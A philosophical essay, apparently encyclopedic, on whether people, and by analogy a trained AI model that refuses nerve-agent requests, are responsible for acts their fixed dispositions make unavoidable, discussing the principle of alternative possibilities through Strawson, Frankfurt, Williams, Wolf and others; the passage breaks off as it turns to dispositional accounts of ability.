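# Moral responsibility for acts that an agent's fixed dispositions make unavoidable

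## Responsibility, blame and the ability to do otherwise

A person is morally responsible for something she has done when it is appropriate to praise or blame her for it. Philosophers disagree about what this requires. One proposed requirement, the ability to do otherwise, comes from everyday excuses, since people who say "I couldn't help it" expect the blame to stop. The excuse works well for a man whom someone pushed, but it is much less clear whether it works for agents who act for their own reasons when their character, illness or training leaves them only one thing to do.

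Suppose a lie under oath would keep a witness's brother out of prison, and she wants him free. But she is too honest to lie, and when asked, she answers truthfully.

Now take a man who steals a scarf from a shop. He doesn't need it or much like it. He has a compulsion to steal, he has fought it for years, and on this afternoon it is stronger than any effort he could make. (Suppose that it really is; how often real compulsions have that strength is a separate, empirical matter.)

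Finally, suppose a company has trained an AI model to refuse requests for instructions on making a nerve agent. The model refuses however users word the request, and it gives the reason that the instructions could kill people.

The witness, the thief and the model each have a fixed disposition, a standing tendency that, at the time of acting, settles what the agent does in the circumstances. The tendency need not be permanent, since the witness might grow corrupt, the thief might recover, and the company might retrain the model. Most people would admire the witness and pity the thief, and many would not know what to say about the model. If all three were equally unable to act otherwise, that inability can't explain these different reactions. Perhaps they differ because the witness values her honesty, while the thief's compulsion works against what the thief values. Or perhaps the origin of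 the disposition matters, since the company deliberately chose the model's and nobody chose the witness's in that way.

### Resentment, gratitude and the objective attitude

Much of the modern discussion starts from P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), which began with ordinary feelings and left the theory of freedom for later. If a man treads on a woman's hand while trying to help her, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but only the contempt gives her reason to resent him. Resentment is one of what Strawson called the reactive attitudes, which are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show in what they do. The person affected feels resentment or gratitude, others feel indignation on that person's behalf, and people feel guilt or remorse about their own conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility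 and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) follows Strawson in defining moral responsibility as being a proper object of these attitudes.

Strawson distinguished two kinds of plea that people offer in response to resentment. Pleas such as "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" remove resentment over the particular injury, but the man remains someone who can be resented. "He's only a child" and "That's purely compulsive behaviour on his part" give the injured party reason to stop seeing him that way at all, temporarily or permanently. The injured party then takes the objective attitude, seeing him as someone to manage, handle, cure or train. Strawson thought one can negotiate with such a person but not reason with him.

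The thief's plea is of this kind, though only where stealing is concerned, and his friends can still resent him for other wrongs. The witness needs no plea, and it would be odd to offer her honesty as an excuse. People take the objective attitude toward the model almost automatically, because its developers literally train it. That alone does not show that the model lacks responsibility. Strawson observed that people can look at normal adults in the same way, out of curiosity or to rest from the strain of involvement, and those adults are still responsible.

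The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* illustrates an older view with Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart, who treated praise and blame as tools for changing behaviour. For Smart, calling someone responsible for an act means assuming that he would have omitted it if given a motive to do so. R. Jay Wallace objected that such a view leaves out the attitude in blame, which looks back at the particular person who did wrong. Smart's test may also rank the agents in the three cases strangely. If the witness's honesty holds against every inducement, she fails the test, while a model that its developers can easily retrain may pass it, provided that retraining counts as supplying a motive.

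### Attributability and accountability

Such cases are uncertain partly because "responsible" has two senses, which the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished in 1996. As Levy explains in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an act is attributable to a person if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. She is accountable for it if others may fairly sanction or benefit her because of it. Fischer and Tognazzini (2011), in *The Physiognomy of Responsibility*, describe this as a contrast between the agent's connection with her action and her possible interactions with a moral community. For example, someone can judge a stranger's remark cowardly, and mean this as a judgement of the stranger, without thinking that anyone is entitled to punish him for it.

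The witness's testimony is attributable to her if anything is. The thief has spent years fighting the urge to steal, so his theft is a poor guide to what he cares about, and it would also be unfair to punish him for losing that fight. In his case, attributability and the fairness of punishment agree. They are more likely to diverge when a person's cruelty is thoroughly his own but he could not have been kind. His act expresses where he stands, so it is attributable to him, but whether he may fairly suffer for it remains open. The reason the model gives in its refusal might express something like a stand on values, or it might only be a form of words that training has made likely. Whether the refusal is attributable to the model depends on which of these is true.

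Blame usually brings some liability to sanction, while praise usually does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry on responsibility offers this difference as one reason philosophers have written much more about blame. Susan Wolf and Dana Nelkin have gone further and questioned whether praise and blame require the same capacities. A condition that exists to keep sanctions fair may therefore matter a lot for blame and little for praise.

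### The principle of alternative possibilities

According to the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP), a person is morally responsible for something she has done only if she could have done otherwise. PAP makes this ability necessary for responsibility, but not sufficient. Someone who had alternatives may still be blameless because she acted in innocent ignorance.

Ordinary judgement seems to support the principle that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the principle, Kurt steals John's lunch, and we blame him until we learn that he had no alternative because a bully coerced him, a neurological disorder compelled him, or someone had brainwashed him. Opponents reply that a brainwashed or compelled man may also have lost the power to weigh reasons or to act on what he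 values, and that this loss could be what excuses him, rather than the lack of alternatives that accompanies it.

The witness is a better test case than Kurt. She understands the question, weighs her brother's interests, and acts on what she values. The only thing she might lack is an alternative. On a strict reading of PAP, she deserves no credit for her honesty because, like the thief, she could not have done otherwise. Anyone who disagrees must reject the principle, loosen it, or show that she could have lied in the relevant sense.

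### Determinism, and why it is a different question

PAP is famous largely because of the debate over determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Nobody controls the remote past or the laws of nature, and the worry is that if our acts follow from them, we don't control our acts either. Incompatibilists conclude that free will, or moral responsibility, cannot exist if determinism is true. Compatibilists hold that it can, and they argue for this in two main ways. Some keep PAP and say that people in a deterministic world can still do otherwise in the sense that matters, while others reject PAP.

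Strawson's lecture seemed to offer a way round the dispute. He argued that we suspend the reactive attitudes because the agent is, for example, a child or deranged, and never because we believe his behaviour was determined. Determinism could not make everyone a child or deranged. As De Mesel (2022) recounts in *Taking the Straight Path*, the philosopher Rajendra Prasad found a gap in this argument. Even if certain conditions inhibit resentment and determinism brings about none of them, it doesn't follow that resentment is appropriate under determinism, since determinism might itself be an inhibitor. To close the gap, Strawson would have to assume that his list of inhibitors was complete, which was the point in dispute. Strawson conceded this in 1995. He also accepted that a person must have been able to act otherwise, but in a sense compatible with determinism, which requires only that the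 person was under no overwhelming compulsion, lacked no material or mental resources, and had an opportunity to act.

Suppose that a man withholds help he could easily have given. On Strawson's later view, to say that he could have helped is to deny that he lacked such things as muscle or money. Strawson thought that the plea "It simply wasn't in his nature to do so" would strengthen the moral judgement against him. This is plausible as an observation about how people react, but it does not show that they are right to react that way. A defender of the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP) will ask why lacking a trait of character should excuse him less than lacking muscle.

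Fixed dispositions and determinism are separate matters. In a world where chance decides when atoms decay and which of two trains the witness catches to court, her honesty can still settle what she says there. A computer program might likewise pick its wording at random when every wording available to it is a refusal. Conversely, if determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature settle whether the witness takes tea or coffee during the recess, even if none of her standing traits does. Proving determinism false would therefore change little about the cases of the witness, the thief and the model.

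### Three moral arguments for the principle

Defenders of the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP) have mostly answered attacks on it and otherwise relied on its plausibility. There are also positive arguments for PAP, and those most relevant to praise and blame start from moral premises.

One appeals to fairness:

1. A person is responsible for an act only if she is a proper target of the reactive attitudes on account of it.
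2. Nobody is a proper target of an attitude that it is unfair to direct at her.
3. It is unfair to praise or blame a person for an act that was, for her, unavoidable.
4. So a person is responsible only for acts that she could have avoided.

As it stands, the argument covers praise as well as blame. The main reply is that the third premise is too close to the conclusion. Our sense of what is fair here is closely connected to the reactive attitudes, so anyone who doubts that blame requires alternatives will also doubt that fair blame requires them. The premise does seem to need independent support. It has some where blame means punishment or lost privileges, because people ordinarily want a fair chance to avoid these, but hardly any where the response is admiration, since it is hard to say whom the witness's admirers are treating unfairly.

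A second line of argument uses the maxim, often associated with Kant, that "ought" implies "can". Suppose that Kristin robs a bank:

1. If Kristin is blameworthy for robbing the bank, she ought not to have robbed it.
2. If she ought not to have robbed it, she could have refrained.
3. So if she is blameworthy for robbing it, she could have refrained.

Copp (1997), in *Defending the principle of alternate possibilities*, uses the maxim that "ought" implies "can" to defend PAP as a principle about blameworthiness. The argument does not extend to praiseworthiness, because someone who does a praiseworthy thing has acted as she should. If a witness tells the truth as she should, the maxim implies only that she could tell the truth and does not show whether she could have lied.

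Critics usually reply by denying the maxim. David Widerker, although he defends PAP, offered a counterexample to the maxim. Jones borrows a rare copy of *Principia Mathematica* and promises to return it by 10 October, but on the 9th a thief steals it, through no fault of Jones's. Widerker held that Jones still ought to return the book and can't. Capes, in *The W-Defense Defended*, answers that after the theft Jones is no longer morally required, all things considered, to return it, even if there is some ideal sense in which he still ought to. Capes's position is more convincing. Jones may well owe the lender an explanation or a replacement, but he can provide those, and owing them doesn't show that he must return a book he no longer has.

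Widerker's own argument for PAP starts from a question put to anyone who wants to blame a person for an unavoidable act: what should he have done instead? Capes sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

1. A person is blameworthy for an act only if it would have been reasonable to expect him not to do it.
2. If he could not have avoided the act, it would not have been reasonable to expect that of him.
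3. So he is not blameworthy for an act that he could not have avoided.

"Expect" here means something like "demand", not "predict", and the expectations are those of a morally competent person who knows the relevant facts. To support the second premise, Capes imagines Sandy and George on a beach, watching a child drown. Sandy can swim out to her, but George cannot because he is recovering from open-heart surgery. We may expect Sandy, but not George, to rescue the child, and the obvious explanation is that only Sandy can. Capes had earlier criticised the argument and found its premises unmotivated, but he now defends them.

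Widerker put his question to Harry Frankfurt, who attacked PAP with what are now called Frankfurt cases. In these cases, something would force the agent to act if he did not do so on his own, but he does, so it never intervenes. The main reply, from Michael McKenna, is to look at what the man has done. He broke a promise for selfish reasons, knowing it was wrong. Frankfurt adds that whatever removed his alternatives had no part in leading him to do it.

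Frankfurt's addition cannot be used for fixed dispositions, because the thief's compulsion and the callous man's callousness each produce the act as well as removing the alternatives. McKenna's part of the reply still applies, though it works better for the callous man than for the thief. If we look at what each man did and why, we find that the callous man was indifferent to another person's need, while the thief lost to an urge that he hates. Widerker's question has real force in the thief's defence and noticeably less in the callous man's, although by hypothesis neither could have done otherwise. This suggests that our judgements don't depend only on avoidability, but it does not refute the second premise, and someone convinced by Sandy and George may decide that blaming the callous man is a mistake.

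The argument does not apply to praise. *The W-defense* (2010), Capes's earlier paper, presents it as support for a version of PAP restricted to blameworthiness. The witness did what she should have done, so there is nothing she should have done instead. Nor does anyone admire her on the grounds that it would have been reasonable to expect her to lie.

A defender who wants PAP to cover the witness as well, without denying her credit, can loosen the principle to require only an alternative at some earlier time, such as when she was forming her character. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, defends a very undemanding condition of this sort, which requires only that the agent was able to act otherwise than she did on some occasion. His argument rests partly on a premise about what a person who is deciding ought to do. The witness almost certainly meets this condition,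 but so does the thief, who has presumably had ordinary choices at other times in his life. The condition therefore cannot explain why we admire her and excuse him.

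## Acts that a person's own character rules out

The witness's friends might say "She couldn't lie to a court" to praise her, while the thief's friends might say "He couldn't leave the scarf alone" to ask for sympathy. Both groups report an inability, and philosophers who want to treat the witness and the thief differently have tried to show that the two inabilities differ in kind.

### Williams's moral incapacity

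Bernard Williams (1995), in *Moral incapacity*, called inabilities like the witness's moral incapacities. A person has a moral incapacity to do something when her own moral character, as she expresses it in deliberation, makes her unable to do it. The inability is thus an expression of her moral life, although the term can suggest that she has no moral sense. Such an incapacity is often a virtue, but Williams insisted that it need not be, because a man who is incapable of even thinking of some course of action may just be feeble.

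For Williams, character includes projects, loyalties and patterns of emotional reaction as well as a sense of duty. A man who finds that he can't sell his late father's boat may therefore have a moral incapacity too, even though the sale would wrong nobody.

To tell a moral incapacity from a phobia, Williams looked at where the incapacity comes in the agent's deliberation. Roman Altshuler sets out the test in a chapter of Perry and Herrera's *The Moral Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (2013). Someone who lives an hour from work doesn't consider getting there in five minutes, because he starts from the fact that he can't. Psychological incapacities work the same way. A man with a crippling fear of water who sees a child drowning knows that he would freeze at the edge, takes this as given, and runs to find someone else. The witness, by contrast, concludes that she can't do it only after thinking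 about her brother, the prison and the oath.

A general disposition to be honest doesn't by itself include the conclusion that one can't lie in a particular case. Altshuler imagines a constable asking a butler whether his master is at home. Many fairly honest butlers would lie and say no. This one considers what his honesty requires here and finds that he has to say yes. Next time he may dismiss the lie at once, but only because he has already done the deliberation that rules it out.

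Another difference is that the man at the water's edge would try to go in and fail, whereas the witness won't try to lie. A moral incapacity also rules out only intentional action. A woman who can't defraud her friend may still sign, by mistake, a letter that has that effect. A physical incapacity, such as being unable to fly, rules out doing the act by mistake as well.

Williams thought that people discover their moral incapacities. They don't choose them, so they can't undo them by choosing. As Williams put it, "Nothing one can lose at will is an incapacity". When a person deliberates, she brings her dispositions to a case she may never have met before, and the result can surprise her. *Moral Incapacity* (Taylor 1995) compares this with Peter Winch's remarks on Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*, where Captain Vere must decide whether to hang a man who is innocent before God. Vere finds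 it morally possible, even necessary. Winch said that he would find it impossible, and that in such cases each person finds out something about himself.

Moral incapacity differs from strong reluctance. A merely reluctant witness sees a strong reason not to lie, but a great enough benefit to her brother would outweigh it. A witness with a moral incapacity won't lie even if others add an incentive. She might still give way under torture, which raises the suspicion that an incapacity is only a reluctance that takes a very strong incentive to overcome. Gary Watson answered with the case of agoraphobics, who can't leave the house but do leave when it catches fire. On his view, this shows that people can overcome an incapacity in extreme circumstances, not that they merely gave some reasons unusual weight under normal conditions. A sceptic could say that the agoraphobics also just needed a strong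 enough incentive, so the comparison won't change anyone's mind. But praise and blame depend on what the witness could do in that courtroom, where she wasn't under torture.

### Difficulties for the deliberative test

Taylor's best-known objection is the case of a revolutionary who has to deal with a traitor to his group. After thinking it over, he decides to shoot the man, but when the moment comes he can't pull the trigger. His incapacity can't be the conclusion of his deliberation, which wholly favoured shooting, yet it looks like a moral incapacity and not like one caused by a fear of loud noises.

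Williams had left room for this by saying that the deliberation need only be possible. The incapacity is moral if the man's dispositions could have led him, by reasoning he would accept, to conclude "I can't kill him". On this reading, the verdict on the revolutionary depends on facts that Taylor's story leaves open. If the man still cares about his old comrade, or about mercy, he could have reasoned from what he values to that conclusion, although he didn't. If the sight of blood simply makes him faint, no such reasoning connects his values to his inability. An onlooker may not know which is the case, and perhaps the revolutionary doesn't either.

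The man who fears water thinks that the child's life is worth the risk and would be glad to lose his fear. So although we could imagine him reasoning "I might drown, so I can't", that reasoning doesn't express what he values. This answers the worry that imaginary deliberation is too easy to construct.

Clark (1999), in *Moral Incapacity and Deliberation*, considers three difficulties: the absence of any actual or possible deliberation, scepticism about whether people such as Luther are incapable of acting otherwise, and conflicts between moral incapacities. The witness might find that she can't lie and also that she can't send her brother to prison. If the judge won't accept silence, she will have to do one of the things she "can't" do. Clark reads the incapacities as qualified by a clause such as "other things being equal", and argues that this doesn't remove the element of necessity. That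 seems right for a witness who is only unable to lie, since she has no competing incapacity that could make lying possible for her.

Clark also recommends extending Williams's account to deal with morally unthinkable acts, and changing it to allow for people who begin to attempt something morally impossible. The revolutionary presumably raised his gun, so the condition "he won't even try" is too strict.

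### Frankfurt's volitional necessity

Harry Frankfurt argued that what a person cares about can leave her unable to bring herself to will something, and he called this volitional necessity. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005), he discusses David Hume's claim that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched isn't going against reason. Frankfurt agreed that this preference involves no error of logic. But he called the choice unthinkable, meaning that a sane person, even with the power and skill to destroy the world, could not choose to do it to avoid a scratch.

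Love is a more ordinary example. A father can't help loving his daughter, so he can't help treating her need as a reason to act, often a decisive one. He didn't choose to love her and couldn't stop by deciding to.

Frankfurt and Williams give deliberation different roles. Williams used it to mark out moral incapacities. Frankfurt thought that a man who had to weigh the world against his finger would show that something was wrong with him, even if he decided to spare the world. Frankfurt also accepted that someone may judge an act appropriate, or even mandatory, and then find that he can't go through with it. Taylor's revolutionary, who is a difficult case for Williams, is therefore a fairly straightforward candidate for volitional necessity, provided that something he cares about stops him.

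Compulsions also leave people unable to help what they do, so Frankfurt distinguished the thief from the loving father by whether each identifies with the desire that moves him. In one of his examples, a man suddenly feels a desire to kill the son he loves. He doesn't really want to kill his son, and Frankfurt held that the desire gives him no reason to fire his pistol. If such a desire proved irresistible, it would move him against his will, and Frankfurt likened its power to a tyrant's. The thief's urge is of this sort. The witness's honesty doesn't overcome her will, because she wholeheartedly wants to tell the truth.

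Williams, too, held that people identify with their moral incapacities, but they may stop doing so. For example, a grown man who can't contradict his father may always have thought of this as respect, then come to see it as a burden and work to overcome it, so far without success. On Altshuler's reading of Williams, his incapacity is now merely psychological. It may be as strong as before, so we can't tell from how firmly a disposition fixes an act whether the act is the agent's own in Williams's or Frankfurt's sense.

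### Luther, the torture offer and the willing addict

In 1521 Martin Luther stood before the emperor Charles V and an assembly of church and state officials, who wanted him to renounce his writings. He refused and, according to tradition, said, "Here I stand. I can do no other." He was physically able to recant and knew how to do it. If the words are literally true, his conscience made recanting impossible, and he endorsed his conscience completely.

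In *Moral Incapacities*, Ton van den Beld (1997) criticises Williams for making moral incapacity too passive. As Altshuler reports the argument, it relies on the prayer that accompanies Luther's declaration that he could not recant, "God help me". Van den Beld argues that a man who needs help to keep to his principles is actively upholding them, not acting under a literal necessity. The prayer is weak evidence for this, because Luther had good reason to ask for help with what the emperor might do to him afterwards. Nobody can now establish how firm Luther was, but the philosophical example needs only a man who really could not have recanted, and it is hard to believe that there has never been one.

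Daniel Dennett offered a case about an ordinary person who is offered money to torture another human being. She will refuse. She is physically able to do it and the money is real, but she cares so much about not doing such things that she has no real option of accepting. She endorses caring this much, although she has probably never thought about it.

A person's inability to do something may come from revulsion rather than from her values. Van den Beld regards most people's inability to commit certain sexual abominations as sheer psychological impotence that has nothing to do with deliberation, and perhaps the refusal to torture is no different. One test is to ask what the same person would do if hurting someone were right. If she can't set a child's broken leg without anaesthetic on a mountainside, even though she thinks she must, she may be unable to bear screams. If she can do that but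 can't torture for money, her inability to torture reflects her values.

Frankfurt's willing addict is different again. His craving for the drug is irresistible, but he doesn't mind being addicted and takes the drug gladly. The unwilling addict, who hates his craving and loses to it, is the usual contrast, and Scanlon describes him as not morally responsible and as suffering a kind of internal unfreedom. Of the willing addict Frankfurt said that he is responsible. Responsibility, as Greenspan explains Frankfurt's position, requires free action, which is a matter of doing what one wants, and doesn't require free will. (Real addictions seem not to work by irresistible craving, so the man is a device for argument.)

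The willing addict endorses taking the drug, but his craving makes the act unavoidable whether or not he endorses it. He would still take the drug if he came to loathe it, whereas Luther could recant if he lost his convictions, because Luther's values both lead him to refuse and rule out the alternative. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats willing addiction as a weak counterexample to the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP). A defender of PAP can point out that the addict is under the kind of compulsion that people usually take to excuse, but it is harder to treat Luther's conscience as an excuse.

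### The argument from Luther

Set out in steps, the case against PAP is as follows:

1. Luther could not have done otherwise than refuse to recant.
2. If PAP is true, a person who could not have done otherwise is not morally responsible for what he did.
3. So if PAP is true, Luther was not morally responsible for refusing.
4. But Luther was morally responsible for refusing, since he deserves praise for it.
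5. So PAP is false.

The second premise only restates PAP. Opponents of PAP support the fourth by appealing to how people react. Hardly anyone admires Luther less on hearing that he couldn't have recanted, and many admire him more.

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid gives a defender of PAP a reason to reject the fourth premise. An ancient author had said of Cato, a Roman famous for his integrity, that he was good because he could not be otherwise. Taken literally, Reid wrote in 1788, this praises Cato's constitution, "which was no more the work of Cato, than his existence". Similarly, we may admire Luther's conscience as we would a singer's natural voice, and then mistakenly give him moral credit for it.

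Reid is right that admiration isn't always moral credit, but his reply is less convincing about Luther. Luther considered the danger, held to his beliefs, and refused because of them, which is not much like having a good voice. An innocent man who went free because the witness told the truth would be grateful to her, and he would find it strange to hear that he owed his gratitude to her constitution rather than to her. Reid would have to say that this man is confused. Reid would also have to accept that a person whose honesty grows firm enough stops deserving credit for acting on it, unless the credit comes from what she did earlier.

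Frankfurt rejected the assumption behind Reid's remark. He held that a person becomes responsible for his character by identifying with some of his dispositions and treating them as his own, whether or not he produced them. Someone who shares Reid's intuition is unlikely to accept this, because Cato's identifying with his honesty may itself be a product of the constitution he was born with. The disagreement is about whether credit for an act requires some credit for its source. Many defenders of PAP try to accommodate Reid's intuition by locating the alternatives in the earlier choices that formed Luther's character.

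Christian List rejects the first premise instead. He holds that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values. On this view Luther had an alternative, so one can keep PAP and still praise him. The reply depends on a particular theory of what an agent is able to do, and it conflicts with Williams and Frankfurt, who both thought that people can't give up such commitments at will. If Luther could recant only by abandoning his values, and he couldn't abandon them there and then, it seems that he couldn't recant then either.

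List's defenders might answer that Luther had everything he needed except the wish to recant. Frankfurt would agree, since he said the same of anyone who finds an act unthinkable, so the dispute is about which sense of "could" belongs in PAP. A sense that sets aside the person's values has appealing results in the earlier cases. The witness could have lied, and the callous man, who withholds help because he doesn't care, could have helped. The thief still couldn't have left the scarf, because his urge to steal isn't one of his values. But a defender of PAP who adopts this sense must explain why a compulsion takes away an alternative and a commitment doesn't, when the person can't get rid of either by trying.

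### Praise without alternatives

Susan Wolf accepts the verdict on Luther but still applies PAP to blame. In her main example, a woman sees a boy drowning in the sea and, without consciously deliberating, jumps in and saves him. Wolf stipulates that the woman could not have refrained, given her character and the circumstances. She suggests that the reason may simply be that the woman understands the situation so well and her moral commitment is so strong. Wolf thinks the woman deserves praise. But she thinks that someone doesn't deserve blame when kleptomania or a terrible upbringing leaves him unable to do the right thing for the right reasons.

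The asymmetry looks odd at first, as if she had one rule for people she likes. In fact she derives it from a single condition, roughly in these steps:

1. A person is responsible for an act only if she was able to do the right thing for the right reasons.
2. Someone who does the right thing for the right reasons plainly has that ability, whether or not she could have done anything else.
3. Someone who does wrong has that ability only if she could have done something other than what she did.
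4. So blame requires the ability to do otherwise, and praise for a right act done for right reasons doesn't.

The conclusion follows, and the argument depends mainly on its first premise. Wolf supports that premise by pointing out that an ability to act against good reasons would add little. Russell (2024) recounts in *Deep Responsibility and "Morality"* that she called this "a very strange ability to want". The rescuer would be no more responsible, and no freer in any way worth having, if she had also been able to watch the boy drown. Wolf also doesn't have to praise every unavoidable good deed. People are less inclined to praise a man's generosity when a disorder compels him to give his things away, and she can agree with them because he isn't acting for the right reasons.

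Wolf's condition also explains why blame seems out of place in cases where Frankfurt's account would hold the agent responsible. In her example, a brutal dictator has raised his son JoJo to share his values. JoJo acts cruelly and wholeheartedly approves of doing so. Wolf holds that he is not responsible in the sense that makes blame deserved, because he can't see what is wrong with what he does. She contrasts him with Rose, a professor who watches television when she ought to be grading papers. Rose can recognise what she ought to do, and nothing prevents her from doing it.

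In *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility* (2011), Dana Nelkin defends the closely related position that people are responsible for what they do exactly when they are able, in doing it, to recognise good reasons and act for them. She supports this partly with the maxim that "ought" implies "can", which bears on blame and not on praise, as in Copp's defence of PAP. She also appeals to the unfairness of blaming people who had no opportunity to do better, which has no obvious counterpart in praise.

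Nelkin holds that blame requires the ability to do otherwise, but praise does not. The catalogue abstract of her book states this asymmetry backwards, though the definition in the same abstract implies the correct version. A wrongdoer who was able to act for good reasons must have been able to do something else, while a person who acts well for good reasons is already using that ability. Vilhauer (2015), in *Free Will and the Asymmetrical Justifiability of Holding Morally Responsible*, also reports that Nelkin and Wolf require alternatives only for blame.

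### Fischer and Ravizza's objections

Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, agree that the rescuer deserves praise and argue that blame doesn't require the ability to do otherwise either. In their example "Hero", Martha sees a struggling child, deliberates quickly and saves him. If she had considered not saving him, irresistible guilt would have driven her into the water, but she never considered it. In "Villain", Joe has decided to push a child off a pier. Max, who wants the child dead, has secretly put a device in Joe's brain that would force him to do it if he began to waver. Joe pushes the child for his own reasons without wavering, so the device does nothing. Joe seems as blameworthy as anyone could be, even though he couldn't have done otherwise.

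Wolf sometimes states her thesis in terms of psychological determination, meaning that the agent's psychological history and the psychological laws that apply to him leave him only one choice. A device that is merely ready to intervene may not determine Joe's choice in that sense, so Fischer and Ravizza change the story. Max now uses the device to give Joe an irresistible desire to push the child. Joe has already resolved to do so, so the desire plays no part in what he does, but it would make him push the child if he began to reconsider. Fischer and Ravizza judge that Joe is still to blame.

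They argue that Wolf generalised from too narrow a set of examples. In all her cases of excused wrongdoing, the factor that excuses the person also helps cause the act, as the kleptomaniac's urge does. In "Villain", the factor that would excuse Joe if it operated plays no part in his act. The kleptomaniac's case therefore doesn't show that every wrongdoer without alternatives is blameless.

That is a good objection to Wolf's thesis as she stated it. Fischer and Ravizza see that she could retreat to a weaker thesis: when whatever makes an act inevitable also helps to bring it about, some people deserve praise for acting well, but none deserve blame for acting badly. They call this thesis "highly attenuated" and doubt that it relieves the traditional worries about free will. But it is the thesis that matters for fixed dispositions, because the witness's honesty and the callous man's indifference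 produce their acts rather than serving only as backups. "Villain" therefore leaves open whether the callous man is to blame.

Fischer and Ravizza come closer to answering that in a later argument, which Russell summarises. They say we excuse addicts and kleptomaniacs because something has impaired their ability to recognise and respond to reasons, not because they lacked alternatives. If so, a wrongdoer whose ability is intact could be blameworthy for an unavoidable act. Wolf will reply that this ability is impaired in a man whom another person's need could not have moved. Much then depends on whether his callousness is an inability to respond to reasons or only a settled refusal to, and these can be hard to tell apart from the outside.

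Altshuler describes a man who can't refuse his beloved anything, even when pleasing her means embezzling from the orphanage in his care. Williams, who thought that a person who accepts responsibility for anything must accept it for acts that express his character, and that a moral incapacity is no defence, would have blamed him. "I couldn't say no to her" sounds more like a confession than an excuse. But this man knows what the orphans need and can presumably recognise it as a reason not to steal. JoJo can't recognise such reasons, so "I couldn't see that it was wrong" would be a better excuse for him, if true. These two cases suggest that the ability to recognise a reason matters more to blame than the ability to act on it at that moment, whereas Wolf requires more than recognition.

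Fischer and Ravizza point out that if determinism is true and nobody in a deterministic world can do otherwise, then on Wolf's view nobody is ever to blame, though people may still deserve praise. Wolf answers that only psychological determination would excuse people, and that physical determinism leaves someone like Rose free to grade her papers. Russell doubts that Wolf can excuse JoJo and still blame Rose. Things Rose doesn't control, such as her upbringing, lack of sleep or stress, may also explain her lapse, and if everyone has an excuse of this kind, nobody is to blame.

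The asymmetry may also appeal to us partly because blame requires more certainty than praise that the person acted freely. Vilhauer argues for this difference without taking a side on whether praise and blame require different kinds of control. Harming people needs a stronger justification than benefiting them, he argues, and blame often harms while praise often benefits. So he would allow seriously harmful blame only if nobody could reasonably doubt that the person acted freely. He would allow harmless praise as long as one can reasonably doubt that the person did *not* act freely. In his comparison, a mere possibility of rain is reason enough to take an umbrella, but it doesn't excuse you from helping to pay for a well in a drought-stricken village that once hid you from assassins. By this standard, the witness's neighbours may praise her while philosophers still disagree about whether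 she could have lied, but the callous man's neighbours may not ruin him unless it is beyond reasonable doubt that he acted freely.

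## Whether a fixed disposition takes away an ability

The witness knows how to lie. She bluffs at poker, and she once invented a dentist's appointment to keep a surprise party secret. Her friends know this and still say she couldn't have lied to the court. They aren't contradicting themselves, because "can" has several senses, and she could have lied in only some of them.

### General and specific ability

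A general ability is a skill or capacity that a person has across many situations, while a specific ability is the power to do something here and now. In *Dispositional Abilities*, Whittle (2010) gives the example of Ben, an excellent swimmer. Someone has tied him to a chair, and he watches as a child drowns in a lake. Ben still has the general ability to swim, but he lacks the specific ability, so nobody would hold him responsible for failing to save her.

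Whittle also describes Olive, whose time in a concentration camp has left her unable to disobey orders from anyone except a man called Derek. Derek tells her to smash some windows, and she does, although she knows she could refuse. Olive has no general ability to disobey orders, but this hardly excuses her, since she could have disobeyed this one. If responsibility requires an ability to do otherwise, it seems to require the specific ability.

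The witness's skill at poker therefore doesn't show that she had the alternative that the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP) requires, and the thief's walking past most shops without taking anything doesn't show that he had it either. We need to know what each of them could do on that day. The comparison with Ben no longer helps here, because the rope is plainly part of Ben's situation, but it is unclear whether the witness's honesty is part of hers.

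What is possible depends on which facts a speaker holds fixed, as Knowles (2025) explains in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*. Suppose two spectators at a trial agree about every fact of the case. One says that the witness could have lied, since nobody was threatening her and nobody could have checked her story. The other says that she couldn't have, given her conscience. The first spectator holds fixed only the outer circumstances, while the second also holds fixed the witness's traits. "She could not have done otherwise" is therefore false on the first spectator's reading and true on the second's.

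The thief also could have left the scarf alone if we hold fixed only the shop, the scarf and the absence of threats, but not if we hold fixed his compulsion as well. So neither reading distinguishes the witness from the thief.

### "If she had chosen to"

G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer, among others, proposed the simple conditional analysis, on which a person could have done otherwise if she would have done otherwise had she chosen to. The analysis appealed to compatibilists because such conditionals can be true even if determinism is true. For example, salt that is never put in water would dissolve if it were, even if the past determines that it never will be.

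By this analysis the witness could have lied, because she would have lied if she had chosen to. Whether the thief could have left the scarf depends on how his compulsion works. If he chooses to walk away and his hand takes the scarf anyway, he couldn't have left it. But if the urge prevents him from ever choosing to walk away, it is still true that he would have left the scarf if he had chosen to, so he counts as having been able to leave it. That is an odd result, since a compulsion that prevents the choice seems to leave him less freedom than one that only stops him from carrying it out.

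Keith Lehrer made the difficulty famous in 1968. In Wallace's version, from *A Dilemma for Reductive Compatibilism* (2021), a man is so afraid of the colour red that he would never try, want or decide to eat a piece of red candy. His hands and jaw work, so he would have eaten the candy if he had tried. Yet he can't eat it, because he can't bring himself to try. Whittle mentions a more extreme case, a man in a coma who would walk if he chose to.

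The obvious repair is to add that the agent must also have been able to choose the act. But if we analyse that ability in the same way, it means that the witness would have chosen to lie if she had chosen to choose to, and we can ask again whether she could have done that. Roderick Chisholm made the related point that trying is already doing something, so an account of what people can do has to cover what they can try to do. Williams and Frankfurt both held that people like the witness can't bring themselves to will certain acts, and we can't settle whether they were right just by knowing that she would have lied if she had chosen to.

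### Abilities as dispositions

Michael Smith, Michael Fara and Kadri Vihvelin think that Moore and Ayer had the right idea but a crude view of dispositions. Their position, the new dispositionalism, starts from two ways in which something can have a disposition without manifesting it.

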